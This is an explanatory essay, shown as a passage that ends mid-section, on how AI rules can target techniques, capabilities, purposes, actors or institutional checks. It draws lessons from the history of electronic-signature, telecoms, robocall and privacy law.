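# Regulating AI Capabilities or the Actors and Purposes Behind Them

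## What a rule about AI can aim at

AI regulation consists of the binding rules governments use to try to influence how people develop, sell and use artificial intelligence. Every such rule has to specify what it covers. Some rules restrict a particular method, such as face recognition. Others restrict any system above a certain level of ability, certain uses, or certain companies and their customers. Still others restrict the officials who decide to use the technology, rather than the technology itself. The choice determines who has to obey the rule and affects how quickly it goes out of date.

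The term "AI" is little help in drawing these lines. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) compared existing definitions of AI with European and American standards for legal definitions and judged them too broad and too vague. Many of them cover a chess program, which needs no regulation. A definition based on achieving goals excludes a driverless car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goals. Schuett advises legislators to start with the risk they want to reduce and then define what causes it, which may be a system's technical approach, application, or capabilities.

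### Five targets

Those three causes correspond to three of the five targets in the table below. The other two concern people and institutions. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules for the most advanced AI should apply to large developers as companies, whichever models they build. Checks on power-holders, such as warrants and audits, are much older than AI.

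Suppose a city council fears that its police will use video of demonstrations to find out who took part. It could draft a rule in any of five ways.

| Type of rule | What brings someone under it | The city's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Technique rule | Use of a named method | No city department may use face recognition. |
| Capability rule | What a system can do, or its score on a measure of that ability | No city department may run a system that can put names to strangers on video. |
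| Purpose rule | What someone uses a system for, whatever the technology | No city employee may identify people in order to record who attended a protest. |
| Actor rule | Who builds, sells or uses the system | The police department may not buy or operate systems for identifying people on video. |
| Institutional check | A power-holder's decision to use the system | The police may identify people from video only with a judge's warrant, and must log every search for an outside auditor. |

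All five drafts bind people, including the two that describe machines. Leenes (2019), in *Of Horses and Other Animals of Cyberspace*, relays the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses's objection to the phrase "technology regulation". Bennett Moses argues that such regulation generally targets a "socio-technical landscape", meaning equipment together with the people and practices around it. The drafts differ in which feature of that landscape they use to identify the conduct that worries the council.

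### What each draft misses and what it catches

The face-recognition ban is the simplest to enforce, since an inspector mostly needs to know what software the department runs. San Francisco and Boston have adopted bans of this general type. Much depends on the definition. One that Schuett takes from European data-protection authorities covers the automatic processing of images of faces to identify people, verify who they are or sort them into categories. Under that wording the police could still recognise protesters by their gait, their tattoos or the phones they carried, and an officer could still sit down with the footage and a stack of photographs. A detective, on the other hand, could no longer unlock a work phone by looking at it, because that is verification. (Schuett himself lists face recognition as an application and keeps "technical approach" for methods such as supervised learning,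 in which a program learns from labelled examples. It counts as a technique here because it is one of several ways to identify someone.)

The capability draft covers gait and tattoos as well as faces, but it also applies to systems that nobody bought for surveillance. A general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and serve as a component in many products, may well be able to name people in photographs. If so, the parks department would lose a tool it uses to write letters. The council would also need a test for whether a system "can" identify strangers. If the test requires naming the right person nine times in ten, the rule would not cover a system that is right six times in ten, even though that system is more likely to send officers to the wrong address.

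The purpose draft comes closest to what the council fears, since it covers the officer with the photographs and leaves the parks department alone. But violations are hard to prove. A search for the man who broke a window and a search for everyone who marched beside him may use the same footage and software and leave identical log entries. Police can give the broken window as their reason and keep all the names. The draft also covers some harmless uses by mistake, though fewer. An officer who lists the march's stewards to plan an evacuation has, on a literal reading, recorded who attended.

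Under the actor draft, the council only has to find out what the police department owns. But a county sheriff, a federal agency, a private security firm or a volunteer with a website could make the identifications and pass them to the department. The department's missing-persons unit also loses a way to find a lost child.

The warrant requirement allows any search that a judge outside the police approves beforehand, and it leaves a record. Its value to protesters therefore depends on how independent the judge is and how complete the log is. A judge who signs every application would allow the searches that the council fears. The requirement also delays urgent searches, such as one for an abducted child, unless the council writes an exception for emergencies, which the police may then interpret too broadly.

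Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it covers cases that, given its objective, do not need regulation, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases it should cover. All five drafts are both. Whether a rule makes either error depends on its aim. Covering the lost child is a mistake because the council was worried about protesters, but a council that objected to police identifying anyone on video would consider it correct. Schuett links over-inclusion to the principle of proportionality, under which EU action may not go beyond what its objectives require, and under-inclusion to ineffectiveness.

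In Schuett's comparison, only definitions by application avoided over-inclusion, no type avoided under-inclusion, and only definitions by capability clearly coped with technical progress. He therefore recommends combining elements, and gives the example of a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". Combining elements reduces over-inclusion, so this rule would not cover the detective's phone. But each condition joined by "and" also creates a way to avoid the rule. Police who bought a face-recognition system that learned by some other method would escape it altogether. Joining conditions with "or" makes a rule harder to avoid but increases over-inclusion.

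### Triggers, obligations and proxies

A single rule can also combine targets. Its trigger is the fact that brings someone under the rule, its obligation is what that person must then do, and the two can aim at different things. The city could use a capability trigger that covers any system able to name strangers on video, but require the warrant and the log instead of banning the system. The parks department would keep its letter-writing tool and would need a warrant only if it wanted to start naming people.

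Many real proposals are mixtures of this kind. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a trigger based on a property of the model, the use of more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training. Its obligations fell on the developer, who would have had to submit a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or damage above $500 million. Ball and Ramakrishnan object mainly to the trigger. They would replace it with a fact about the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, and they leave open how strict the obligations should be. Disputes over AI bills often treat the trigger and the obligations as a single question, although someone who thinks a threshold is badly chosen may not object to safety plans.

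Training compute, the number of operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is a measurable proxy for what legislators really care about. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk, and that definitions with such layers are especially prone to drift from their purpose. Part of the danger is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. For example, a developer can avoid the rule by keeping a model just under the compute threshold.

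Proxies are still unavoidable, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say that using one is no objection to a law. The Federal Reserve scrutinizes American banks more closely once they hold $250 billion in assets, although size is only a rough sign of the harm a bank's failure would do. That example comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote at Newsom's request. The group suggests judging a threshold by when the quantity can be known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. Compute does well on the first criterion because a developer can estimate it before training begins, whereas test results require a finished model and effects on society appear only after release. This largely explains why legislators keep choosing compute, even though the working group considers it a poor predictor of risk and would use it, if at all, as an easy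 first filter.

A proxy can cover too few models or too many, as successive drafts of SB 1047 illustrate. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test was there in case better methods produced powerful models from less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, the final version covered only models that exceeded the compute threshold and also cost more than $100 million to train. The added cost requirement would exclude ordinary models if compute became cheap enough for them to cross the threshold.

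Neither wording dealt with a change in where capability comes from. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe how OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, performed better the longer it worked on a question, so part of its ability came from inference compute, the arithmetic a trained model uses each time it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed existing compute-threshold regimes and found that every one attached its obligations to training compute rather than inference compute. Updating the number would not fix this. American export controls on supercomputers had already run into the same problem. The Clinton administration repeatedly raised a threshold expressed in theoretical operations per second, until the unit of measurement became obsolete and the controls were ineffective at best for several years.

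### The Collingridge dilemma

Legislators also have to decide when to act, which better drafting cannot settle. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early in a technology's life, society could control it but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

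The city council faces this problem on a small scale. Before the police buy an identification system, the council has only its own fears and the supplier's sales material to go on. Five years later it may have evidence of abuses, but by then the city will have a long contract, officers will have learned to rely on the system, prosecutors will have cases that depend on it, and the supplier will have a strong incentive to lobby for renewal.

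The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* looks back over four decades of environmental and safety regulation and argues that the dilemma is less disabling than its starkest statement implies. New technologies often do harm through familiar mechanisms. A new kind of engine still emits pollutants that chemists understand, so regulators can act before they have long experience of the engine. In civil aviation and nuclear power, where there have been few disasters to learn from, engineers and operators built precaution into the equipment and the daily routine. The article finds control harder where the mechanism of harm is new, where the harm depends on how people respond politically or socially, and where the technology consists of "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined" capabilities.

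General-purpose AI fits that last description well, more so than the council's worry does. Police forces kept lists of demonstrators long before software could help, so the council already knows what the harm looks like, even if it cannot guess which tool will cause it next. That favours defining the harm early without specifying the tool. Collingridge's remedies, as Genus and Stirling list them, include keeping options open and managing entrenchment. For the city, this might mean a one-year contract instead of a ten-year one, whichever of the five drafts it adopts.

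### Three meanings of technology neutrality

People who call for technology-neutral law roughly want to leave the tool open, with rules that specify results or functions without naming or favouring a technology. In *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality* (2007), Reed observed that advocates use the term in several divergent senses, and questioned whether neutrality is as desirable as "motherhood and apple pie". Maxwell and Bourreau distinguish three meanings in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation* (2015).

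**A rule can state the result and leave the method open.** For example, a regulator sets a limit on radio interference and lets each operator choose the equipment that meets it. The council could likewise require that nobody be able to put names to faces in stored protest footage, and let the police choose between blurring and deletion. Such rules burden those who have to comply, particularly small firms, which may have to guess what will satisfy the rule, and inspectors, who have to measure an outcome instead of looking for a component. Maxwell and Bourreau think such standards generally promote innovation, but may be the wrong choice where compliance is hard to verify and failure would be grave, as in a nuclear power plant.

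**Apply the same principles to all technologies.** This meaning concerns a law's scope. The American ban on unfair and deceptive business practices covers both websites and shops, and the city's purpose draft covers both notebooks and cameras. The regulator can respond to new technologies without waiting for a new statute. But it may also regulate a new market before there is any evidence of a problem there, and companies unsure whether an old rule will cover their new product may delay investing in it.

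Neutrality can mean **not picking winners**, so that regulators don't use rules to push a market towards the technology or structure they prefer. European governments did this deliberately in the 1990s, when they imposed the GSM standard for mobile phones to create a single market for handsets. Maxwell and Bourreau leave open whether that worked better than a voluntary standard would have, but argue that such choices grow riskier as the technology's future becomes less certain. A rule can also pick a winner by accident. If the council bans face recognition but not gait recognition, it gives the makers of gait-recognition software an advantage.

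A law may be neutral in one of these senses but not another. If the council required every identification system to include the same approved blurring program, it would treat all technologies alike but also dictate the method and give one supplier the market. Praising or criticizing an AI law as "technology-neutral" means little until the speaker says which sense they mean.

### Two tests

A rule about AI, neutral or not, has to withstand two kinds of pressure, one of which comes from changes in the technology. To survive capability change, a rule must still cover the conduct its drafters had in mind, and not much else, after AI becomes cheaper, becomes more capable or starts to work differently. The face-recognition ban falls short once another method identifies people equally well.

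The other pressure a rule must withstand is evasion by governments. A government determined to do what a rule forbids has more ways to evade it than any company, because it can classify the records, borrow the system from another agency, appoint the auditor or change the law. A rule may withstand one pressure but not the other. The city's purpose draft would still apply however much the software changed, but a police chief could defeat it on the day it took effect by lying about the purpose of a search.

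## What electronic signatures and telecoms taught about naming a technology

In the 1990s, legislators wanted contracts made over the internet to be as binding as contracts on paper. Some wrote a particular kind of cryptography into law, while others described what a signature has to achieve and left the method open. Because they faced much the same problem within a few years of each other, comparing their laws comes close to an experiment on rules that name a technique.

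### How a public-key signature works

An email is easy to forge, and any of the dozens of computers it may pass through could alter it. Public-key cryptography, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman described in 1976, addresses both problems. Suppose a hotel emails an order for 200 chairs to a supplier it has never dealt with. The hotel's software has generated two related numbers, a private key that the hotel keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signature works in three steps.

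1. The hotel's software runs the order through a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short number called a digest. Scoville (1999), in *Clear Signatures, Obscure Signs*, gives a toy version that adds up the numerical codes of all the characters and keeps the last three digits. One message in a thousand would share a given digest under that scheme. Real hash functions make a match practically impossible to find.
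2. The software encrypts the digest with the private key. The result is the signature, and it travels with the order.
3. The supplier's software computes the digest of the order it received, uses the public key to recover the digest from the signature, and compares the two. If they differ, someone has changed the order or signed it with another key.

In RSA, a widely used scheme, the hotel computes the signature *s* = *h*<sup>d</sup> mod *n*, where *h* is the digest, *d* is the private key, and "mod *n*" means the remainder after dividing by *n*. The supplier recovers *h* as *s*<sup>e</sup> mod *n*, where *e* and *n* are public. With the tiny values *n* = 33, *d* = 7 and *e* = 3, a digest of 5 produces the signature 14, the remainder when 5<sup>7</sup> (78,125) is divided by 33. The supplier cubes 14 to get 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5, the original digest. To find *d*, a forger needs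 the prime factors of *n*, which are obvious for 33 but extremely hard to find for a suitable number hundreds of digits long.

This arithmetic shows that whoever holds the private key signed the order, but not that the hotel holds it. A swindler could generate a pair of keys and publish one under the hotel's name. To prevent this, a certification authority checks the hotel's identity papers and issues a certificate, an electronic document that links the hotel's name to its public key. The authority signs the certificate with its own private key, and a higher authority vouches for the first one in the same way. The authority also publishes a list of certificates it has revoked, for example because a thief has copied a private key, and a careful supplier checks that list before shipping the chairs. The keys, certificates, authorities and lists make up a public key infrastructure, or PKI.

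### Utah's Digital Signature Act

In March 1995, Utah became the first American state to write this arrangement into a statute. *Misplaced Priorities* (Biddle, 1996) describes a hierarchy headed by a division of the state's commerce department, which licensed the certification authorities. A licensed authority had to post a financial guarantee, undergo a yearly audit, use reasonably secure equipment and confirm each customer's identity. Only lawyers, financial institutions, title companies and certain public bodies could apply for a licence until the legislature dropped that restriction in 1996. An authority could operate without a licence, but the Act's legal presumptions in favour of a signature applied only if a licensed authority backed it.

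The Act was a technique rule, but it rewarded the technique it named, whereas the city council's face-recognition ban would forbid one. It placed heavy burdens on the people it was supposed to benefit. A customer had to take reasonable care of the private key and compensate the authority for losses caused by a false statement, even if the customer had only been negligent. Biddle objected that this exposed consumers to potentially unlimited losses. By comparison, American credit-card holders were liable for at most $50 if a thief used their card.

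Other states copied Utah before anyone knew whether its law worked. By 1999, according to Scoville, thirteen had digital signature statutes of general application, and at least six had comprehensive laws that also regulated certification authorities. American Banker's *Utah licenses Zions unit for digital ID* reported that a subsidiary of Zions First National Bank had received a licence from Utah, with a New York company supplying the top-level authority.

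Customers were harder to find. Winn (2001), in *The Emperor's New Clothes*, wrote that internet contracts relying on such certificates were "trivially small in number, if not actually zero", apart from pilot projects and special cases such as the electricity industry, where a federal regulator had set up the system. She cites a press report that VeriSign, a large supplier, had sold financial institutions more than 25,000 certificates for servers since 1998 but only about 345 for individual users.

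Winn explains that in American contract law a signature is evidence that someone meant to be bound, and a key on a hard drive is poor evidence of that. A password-protected key is no safer than its password, which the owner may have taped to the monitor. Businesses also had cheaper ways to manage the risk. Companies that traded regularly could agree on security procedures in a contract beforehand, and shops selling to strangers could accept credit cards and absorb some fraud. The technology writer Jon Udell added in *Utah's PKI experiment* (2002) that nobody wanted to slow down online shopping by adding another registration step for consumers.

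Yet the cryptography was a great success. Web browsers used public keys and certificates to set up encrypted connections with online shops, which they marked with a small padlock. Shoppers didn't have to obtain a certificate, look after a key or know about any of this. Utah's legislators had named a technology that would last, but they had misjudged what people would use it for.

The state then retreated in stages. The Utah Legislature's *An Act Relating to Digital Signatures* (2000) changed one word, so that the commerce division "may" rather than "shall" act as a certification authority. Phil Windley, the state's former chief information officer, wrote in *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (December 2005) that repeal was no bad thing because nobody was using the law. The legislature repealed it through *S.B. 20*, effective May 2006. According to the National Notary Association, it did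 so because PKI had failed to catch on in Utah and because the state's commitment to one technology conflicted with the technology-neutral state and federal laws of 2000.

### Rules that describe what a signature does

The best-known alternative came from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which drafts model statutes for countries to adopt. Its Model Law on Electronic Commerce (UNCITRAL, 1996) accepts any electronic method that serves the same functions as a handwritten signature. Under article 7, the method must identify the person, indicate that the person approves the information, and be as reliable as was appropriate for the purpose, in all the circumstances. A name at the bottom of an email might be reliable enough for an order of chairs but not for the sale of a hotel.

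UNCITRAL's second model law, in 2001, dealt specifically with signatures and stated that its provisions should not exclude or disadvantage any method that met the basic test. The American E-SIGN Act of 2000 is more permissive. It recognises as a signature any electronic sound, symbol or process that a person attaches to a record with the intent to sign it. It forbids courts to reject a signature or contract solely because it is electronic, and it limits states' power to give one technology higher legal status. *The Electronic Signatures Act* (Freedman, 2001) criticised contradictory technology standards within E-SIGN.

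These functional rules spread widely. UNCITRAL's *Possible future work on electronic commerce* (2007) counted 46 American states that had enacted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a neutral model state law that drew on the 1996 text. Utah adopted it in 2000 and kept the Digital Signature Act for six more years. During that time, its residents could choose between the two regimes under the same courts and in the same economy, and hardly anyone chose the certificates.

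That comparison is suggestive, but it gives the neutral laws too much credit. They required little of anyone and largely confirmed what judges were already doing. American courts had long accepted initials, thumbprints and sometimes printed letterheads as signatures if the person intended them to be. Online trade would probably have grown quickly under either kind of law, since most of it depended on credit cards. There is therefore stronger evidence that Utah's Act failed than that neutral drafting caused any success.

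Estonia also suggests that a law can name a method and still succeed. UNCITRAL lists its Digital Signatures Act of 2000 among the laws that recognised only PKI signatures, which Utah's law had also favoured. Estonia began issuing identity cards with signing keys in 2002, made the card compulsory, and gave people public services to use it with. Digital signatures became an ordinary part of life there. Windley had wanted Utah to do something similar by putting a digital signature on every driving licence, but the state left private companies to sell certificates to people who had no pressing reason to buy one.

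The functional test has lasted, though it has been revised. UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2005) changed it to address a loophole. Under the 1996 wording, people who had undoubtedly signed a contract might escape it by arguing that their method of signing had been too unreliable. The revised test also accepts a method that has in fact identified the signer and shown the signer's intention. A draft consolidation of the commission's texts by UNCITRAL (2026) keeps both functions.

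The functional approach could not settle in advance how to treat contracts that automated systems make without human review. The same draft covers these contracts in separate provisions, taken mostly from a 2024 model law. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, the system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. But under an optional provision, the other side may not rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected, if that side knew or should have known that the user did not expect it. If a purchasing program orders 20,000 chairs instead of 200, the problem is who bears the consequences, which a neutral definition of "signature" does not determine.

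### Who really signed?

Neutral rules make it harder to know in advance whether a signature will be valid. Under the 1996 test, a judge decides whether the method was reliable enough, usually after a dispute has begun. UNCITRAL lists thirteen factors the judge may consider, including the equipment, the value of the deal, the custom of the trade and the cost of other methods. A lawyer can apply Utah's rule by looking up whether the certification authority had a licence, but under the 1996 test can only give an opinion on whether the method was appropriate.

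Some of the disputes concern intent. A Massachusetts court held in 2001 that a man had signed his emails by deliberately typing his name at the end. An English court held in 2006 that an email address the software had inserted automatically was not a signature, because nobody had intended it as one. Judges have settled questions like these for centuries, and computers haven't made them much harder.

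Identity is harder to prove. In several German cases, a seller sued for payment after an internet auction and showed that the winning bid came from the defendant's email address and used the defendant's password. The courts found this insufficient, because anyone who knew the password could have placed the bid, and malicious software could have stolen the password. The seller had chosen to trade in this way and so had to bear the risk. One appeal court suggested that the law might presume more in favour of an "advanced electronic signature".

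Neutrality can't explain all of this, because Germany had adopted a PKI-specific signature law in 1997. UNCITRAL suspects that legislation focused on signatures, without a general rule about who sent a message, led some courts to distrust any method outside the statutory definition. Naming a superior method may therefore have cast doubt on ordinary ones. But the problem also arises under neutral law. Winn points out that the American uniform statute creates no presumption about who signed, so the party enforcing a contract has "a very considerable burden of proof to meet". She considers this sensible because it gives businesses that want certainty a reason to develop better systems or agree on common rules, as the card companies did.

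The argument about technology is also about who loses when nobody can prove what happened. Utah's presumptions favoured the supplier who relied on a certificate, so a customer whose key had been stolen would have had to rebut them. Neutral rules leave the supplier to prove that the customer signed, so a consumer might well prefer them despite the uncertainty.

### Europe's two tiers

The EU tried to get the benefits of both approaches. Its 1999 directive on electronic signatures set a neutral minimum, under which courts could not reject a signature merely because it was electronic or lacked an approved certificate. It also created an upper tier of signatures that automatically counted as equal to handwritten ones. To qualify, a signature had to be uniquely linked to the signer, identify the signer, remain under the signer's sole control and reveal any later change to the document. It also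 needed a "qualified" certificate and a secure device. These requirements closely describe a public-key signature, although the list does not mention public keys. UNCITRAL observed that laws of this type usually define their upper tier in terms of public-key infrastructure (PKI).

Few people used the upper tier in its early years, as the European Commission acknowledged in a review in 2006, the year Utah repealed its Act. The failure did less harm than it might have because everyone else's signatures remained valid under the lower tier, and the EU could revise the upper tier without disturbing ordinary contracts. The eIDAS regulation, which replaced the directive in 2016, allowed signing services to keep the customer's key on a remote server, so people no longer needed a smart card and a reader. A 2024 amendment came closer to Estonia's method than to Utah's by requiring each member state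 to offer its residents a digital identity wallet that lets them make qualified signatures free of charge for private purposes.

American lawyers had debated a similar compromise. *Legislating Market Winners* (Biddle, 1997) argued that digital signature laws imposed one view of electronic commerce and that legislators should only remove specific barriers. Melling's *Washington's Electronic Authentication Act* replied that such laws need not pick winners if they supply background rules that the parties can replace by contract. This answers much of the objection when two businesses bargain on equal terms. It helps less when a consumer clicks "I agree", or when a forger uses the name of someone who never agreed to anything. A restriction on AI would also have little effect if people could contract out of it.

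### Neutral telecoms law and the spectrum rule of 2009

Telecoms regulators met the same problem when telephone companies, cable operators and mobile networks began to sell the same services. The EU's 2002 framework replaced separate regimes with one for all "electronic communications networks", whether they carried signals by wire, radio, optical fibre or other electromagnetic means. It told national regulators to take the utmost account of the desirability of technology-neutral regulation. The regulator defines a market, asks whether any company in it has enough power to act largely independently of competitors and customers, and, if so, chooses obligations such as letting rivals use its lines. The heaviest duties in this technology-neutral law therefore target actors, because they depend on a company's market power.

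Germany soon tested this arrangement. While Deutsche Telekom was building a faster network that ran fibre to street cabinets, the German parliament passed a law that largely exempted "new markets" from regulation. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that the law broke EU law by restricting the German regulator's discretion, so a company could not leave the framework just by replacing its equipment.

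The framework's own definitions aged less well. They covered services that consisted wholly or mainly in conveying signals, which seemed a neutral description. Then people moved their conversations to services that run over somebody else's network. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that Gmail fell outside the definition because internet providers, not Google, mainly conveyed the signals. In the same month it held that Skype's paid calls to ordinary telephone numbers fell inside. To users, both companies were in the business of carrying messages between people. By then the EU had adopted a new code with a category for services that let people communicate with each other, whoever runs the network. A functional definition can also contain an assumption about technology, in this case that whoever offers a communications service also transmits the signals.

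Neutrality became a stricter rule for radio spectrum. Governments had traditionally licensed each band of frequencies for a named system, so an operator that wanted to install a better one needed new permission. A 2009 amendment required member states to allow any type of technology in the bands available for communications services, unless they could justify a restriction as necessary for a listed reason, such as avoiding harmful interference, protecting public health or using spectrum efficiently.

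### GSM, the standard that governments chose

The GSM mobile-phone standard is the best argument for naming a technology. Europe's first mobile networks used several incompatible analogue systems, so a phone bought in one country often didn't work in another. In 1987 the European Community reserved a set of frequencies for a single digital system, and operators from across Europe committed to building it. Europe got a single market for handsets, and GSM spread to most of the world.

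The United States had done the reverse, requiring a single analogue standard and then letting each operator choose its own digital one. American operators adopted several incompatible systems, including GSM and CDMA, the latter developed by the Californian company Qualcomm. By 2000 well over half of western Europeans had a mobile subscription, compared with roughly two in five Americans.

Economists have found support for both policies. Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The Evolution of Markets under Entry and Standards Regulation*, compared mobile phone growth across many countries and found that a single standard had considerably sped up the adoption of analogue phones. Their data were too early to show much about digital phones. Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003), in *Standards in Wireless Telephone Networks*, compared the European and American approaches and pointed out that competition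 between standards can have benefits. The main example is CDMA, which might never have reached the market if the American regulator had chosen a standard as early as Europe did. The next generation of mobile networks, including the European one, drew on CDMA's methods.

The raw gap between Europe and America also overstates the effect of the standard. American subscribers usually paid to receive calls as well as to make them, which discouraged people from getting a mobile phone or leaving it switched on. They also had cheap local calls from home. Maxwell and Bourreau were right to leave open whether a voluntary standard would have done as well. A reasonable reading is that the mandate brought phones to Europeans sooner but reduced variety, and that Europe avoided some of the harm from that reduction because America was trying the alternative of having no mandate.

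The 1987 directive reserved frequencies for GSM. This became a handicap once operators wanted to use those frequencies for third-generation networks, so the EU amended the directive in 2009 to admit other systems. By then, the fixed choice of GSM had served well for most of two decades, longer than most people would expect of a law that names a technology.

### One statute, two clauses

The American Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 allows an unusually close comparison between two descriptions of technology, because Congress wrote them at the same time, in the same sentence, to address the same nuisance. The Act forbids calls to mobile phones without the recipient's consent, apart from emergencies and some other exceptions, if the caller uses either an "automatic telephone dialing system" or "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The recipient can sue for $500 per call, and up to three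 times that if the violation was wilful.

The Act defines the dialling system by its mechanism. The equipment must have the capacity to store or produce telephone numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", and to dial them. This described the machines that troubled Congress in 1991, whose random or sequential calls reached hospitals and emergency lines and could tie up all of a business's lines at once. Telemarketers later turned to databases of real customers' numbers, which computers could call or text just as automatically.

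Facebook texted Noah Duguid to warn him that someone had tried to log in to his account. He had no account, and the messages continued after he asked the company to stop. He argued that the statute's definition of an autodialer covered any equipment that could store numbers and dial them automatically. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him. It held that an autodialer must use a random or sequential number generator to store or produce numbers, and Duguid had not alleged that Facebook's system did. The Court noted that his reading would have covered virtually every modern mobile phone. It accepted that the statute might be out of date but considered updating it a job for Congress.

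The clause therefore lost much of its force while the nuisance continued. The definition was built around a component that callers no longer needed, which left the judges with a poor choice. A narrow reading missed most modern mass texting, and a broad one could have made ordinary people liable for using their phones.

The Act's wording on voices has held up better. In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The following month the Federal Communications Commission, which administers the Act, ruled that "artificial or prerecorded voice" includes AI-generated voices. The commission didn't need a new statute, because "artificial" also describes a particular person's voice cloned from a short recording, even though nobody could have bought software that did this in 1991.

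But courts no longer have to accept that ruling. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. In *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), a case under this Act, it held that trial courts hearing private lawsuits are not bound by the commission's interpretation. They must read the statute themselves and give the commission's view appropriate respect. Trial judges soon disagreed about whether a text message is a "telephone call" under the Act's do-not-call provision, although the commission had long treated texts as calls.

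The position on AI voices is probably safer because it depends less on the agency. A judge could conclude from a dictionary definition, without the ruling, that a synthetic voice is artificial. Harder cases remain, such as a live caller whose software changes their accent, or a person who types while a machine speaks. Courts may find the commission's opinion persuasive in those cases, but they are not bound by it and may reach different answers.

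### When naming a technology fails

Both clauses mention technology, so a better question than whether a law does so is what people will do if they stop using the technology it names. A marketer who gives up random dialling can disturb just as many people by working from a list, but one who gives up artificial voices has to hire people to talk, which is expensive and limits the number of calls. Naming a technique works fairly well where the alternatives are harmless or too costly to use on a large scale. By this measure, the city council's ban on face recognition looks weak if gait recognition is cheap, and stronger if the only alternative is an officer comparing photographs by eye.

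Legislators' reasons for naming a technology also matter. Europe gained from GSM because everybody used the same system. A government might have a similar reason to require a common format for labelling AI-generated images, but residents gain nothing if every police department identifies protesters by the same method. GSM is therefore good evidence for choosing standards but poor evidence for restricting harmful techniques, since those restrictions aim to prevent a result rather than get everyone to use the same method.

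Utah's experience needs similar care when applied to AI, because an outdated restriction can do more damage than an outdated incentive. People who ignored the signature Utah favoured lost little, since they could still make contracts in other ways. But when callers switched to equipment outside the autodialer definition, the people they called lost a protection they had relied on. The callers had no interest in telling Congress about it, so the businesses that know most about an outdated restriction may also press less for reform.

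Legislators can limit the damage by deciding beforehand what happens when the named technology loses its importance. Europe's signature law had a technology-neutral tier to fall back on, and its spectrum rules make governments justify each technical restriction. The autodialer clause had neither a broader fallback nor a deadline for Congress to review it.

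## Privacy and surveillance law, and the case against neutral rules

Privacy law is a harder test of neutral drafting than signature law, because the people it must restrain often work for the government. Europe's main privacy statute, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), mentions hardly any technology and has worked fairly well as new ones have appeared. The main American statute on access to private messages dates from 1986 and describes the computers of that time. This comparison strongly favors neutral drafting, but some American scholars argue that neutral wording becomes dangerous when a law gives the police a power instead of limiting one.

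### Personal data under the GDPR

The GDPR, which has applied since 2018, covers organisations that handle "personal data", meaning any information about an identifiable living person. According to Recital 15, part of the regulation's introductory explanation of its aims, protection should be technologically neutral and not depend on the techniques used, because organisations could otherwise escape the rules by changing their methods. The regulation therefore covers both a face-recognition database and a cabinet of index cards, provided the cards are in some order.

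Its main obligations concern purpose. An organisation needs one of six legal grounds, such as consent or a contract, to process personal data. It must specify its purpose when it collects the data, and may not later use them in a way incompatible with that purpose. A gym that photographs members for their entry cards cannot simply pass the pictures to a company that trains face-recognition software, whatever method the software uses.

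These ideas predate the GDPR. Most come from a 1995 directive that drew on international guidelines from 1980, and none describes a piece of equipment. Google did not exist in 1995, yet in 2014 the European Court of Justice applied the directive to its search engine. Authorities in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands have since used the GDPR to fine Clearview AI, an American company that built a face-recognition database from pictures on the web. Each member state has an independent data-protection authority, and the Court of Justice settles disputes over the law's meaning. These institutions are part of the reason the law has lasted, because broad wording needs continual interpretation.

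The GDPR leaves much to interpret. Whether a person is "identifiable" depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use, so better software can turn anonymous records into personal data even if the records don't change. The answer may also depend on who holds the records. In 2025 the Court of Justice accepted that coded comments could be personal data for the body that held the key but not necessarily for a consultant who received them without it. European regulators concluded in 2024 that they would have to decide case by case whether an AI model trained on personal data still contains any. A company can therefore be fairly sure that the GDPR covers its business and still not know what it has to do.

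### The computers of 1986

The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 governs how investigators obtain people's messages or information about them. To read a message that a provider has stored for 180 days or less, investigators need a search warrant, which a judge may issue only if there is probable cause, meaning good reason to expect evidence of a crime. For older messages, they can use a subpoena, which needs no judge's approval, or a court order that requires less evidence than a warrant. These weaker requirements also apply to files held by a "remote computing service", a company that stores or processes data for the public.

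Both categories made sense at the time. Storage was expensive and subscribers normally downloaded their mail, so a message that had sat on a provider's computer for six months looked abandoned. Businesses without large computers sent their records over telephone lines to companies that had such machines. Then in 2004 Google offered a gigabyte of free storage with Gmail, its new email service, and told people they would never need to delete a message. Emails that people had kept for years now had less protection than emails that had arrived the day before.

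The Justice Department also argued that investigators needed no warrant for an email the subscriber had opened, even if it was only a day old, because the provider was then merely storing it as a remote computing service. An appeals court covering California and other western states rejected this argument in 2004, but courts elsewhere did not have to follow the ruling.

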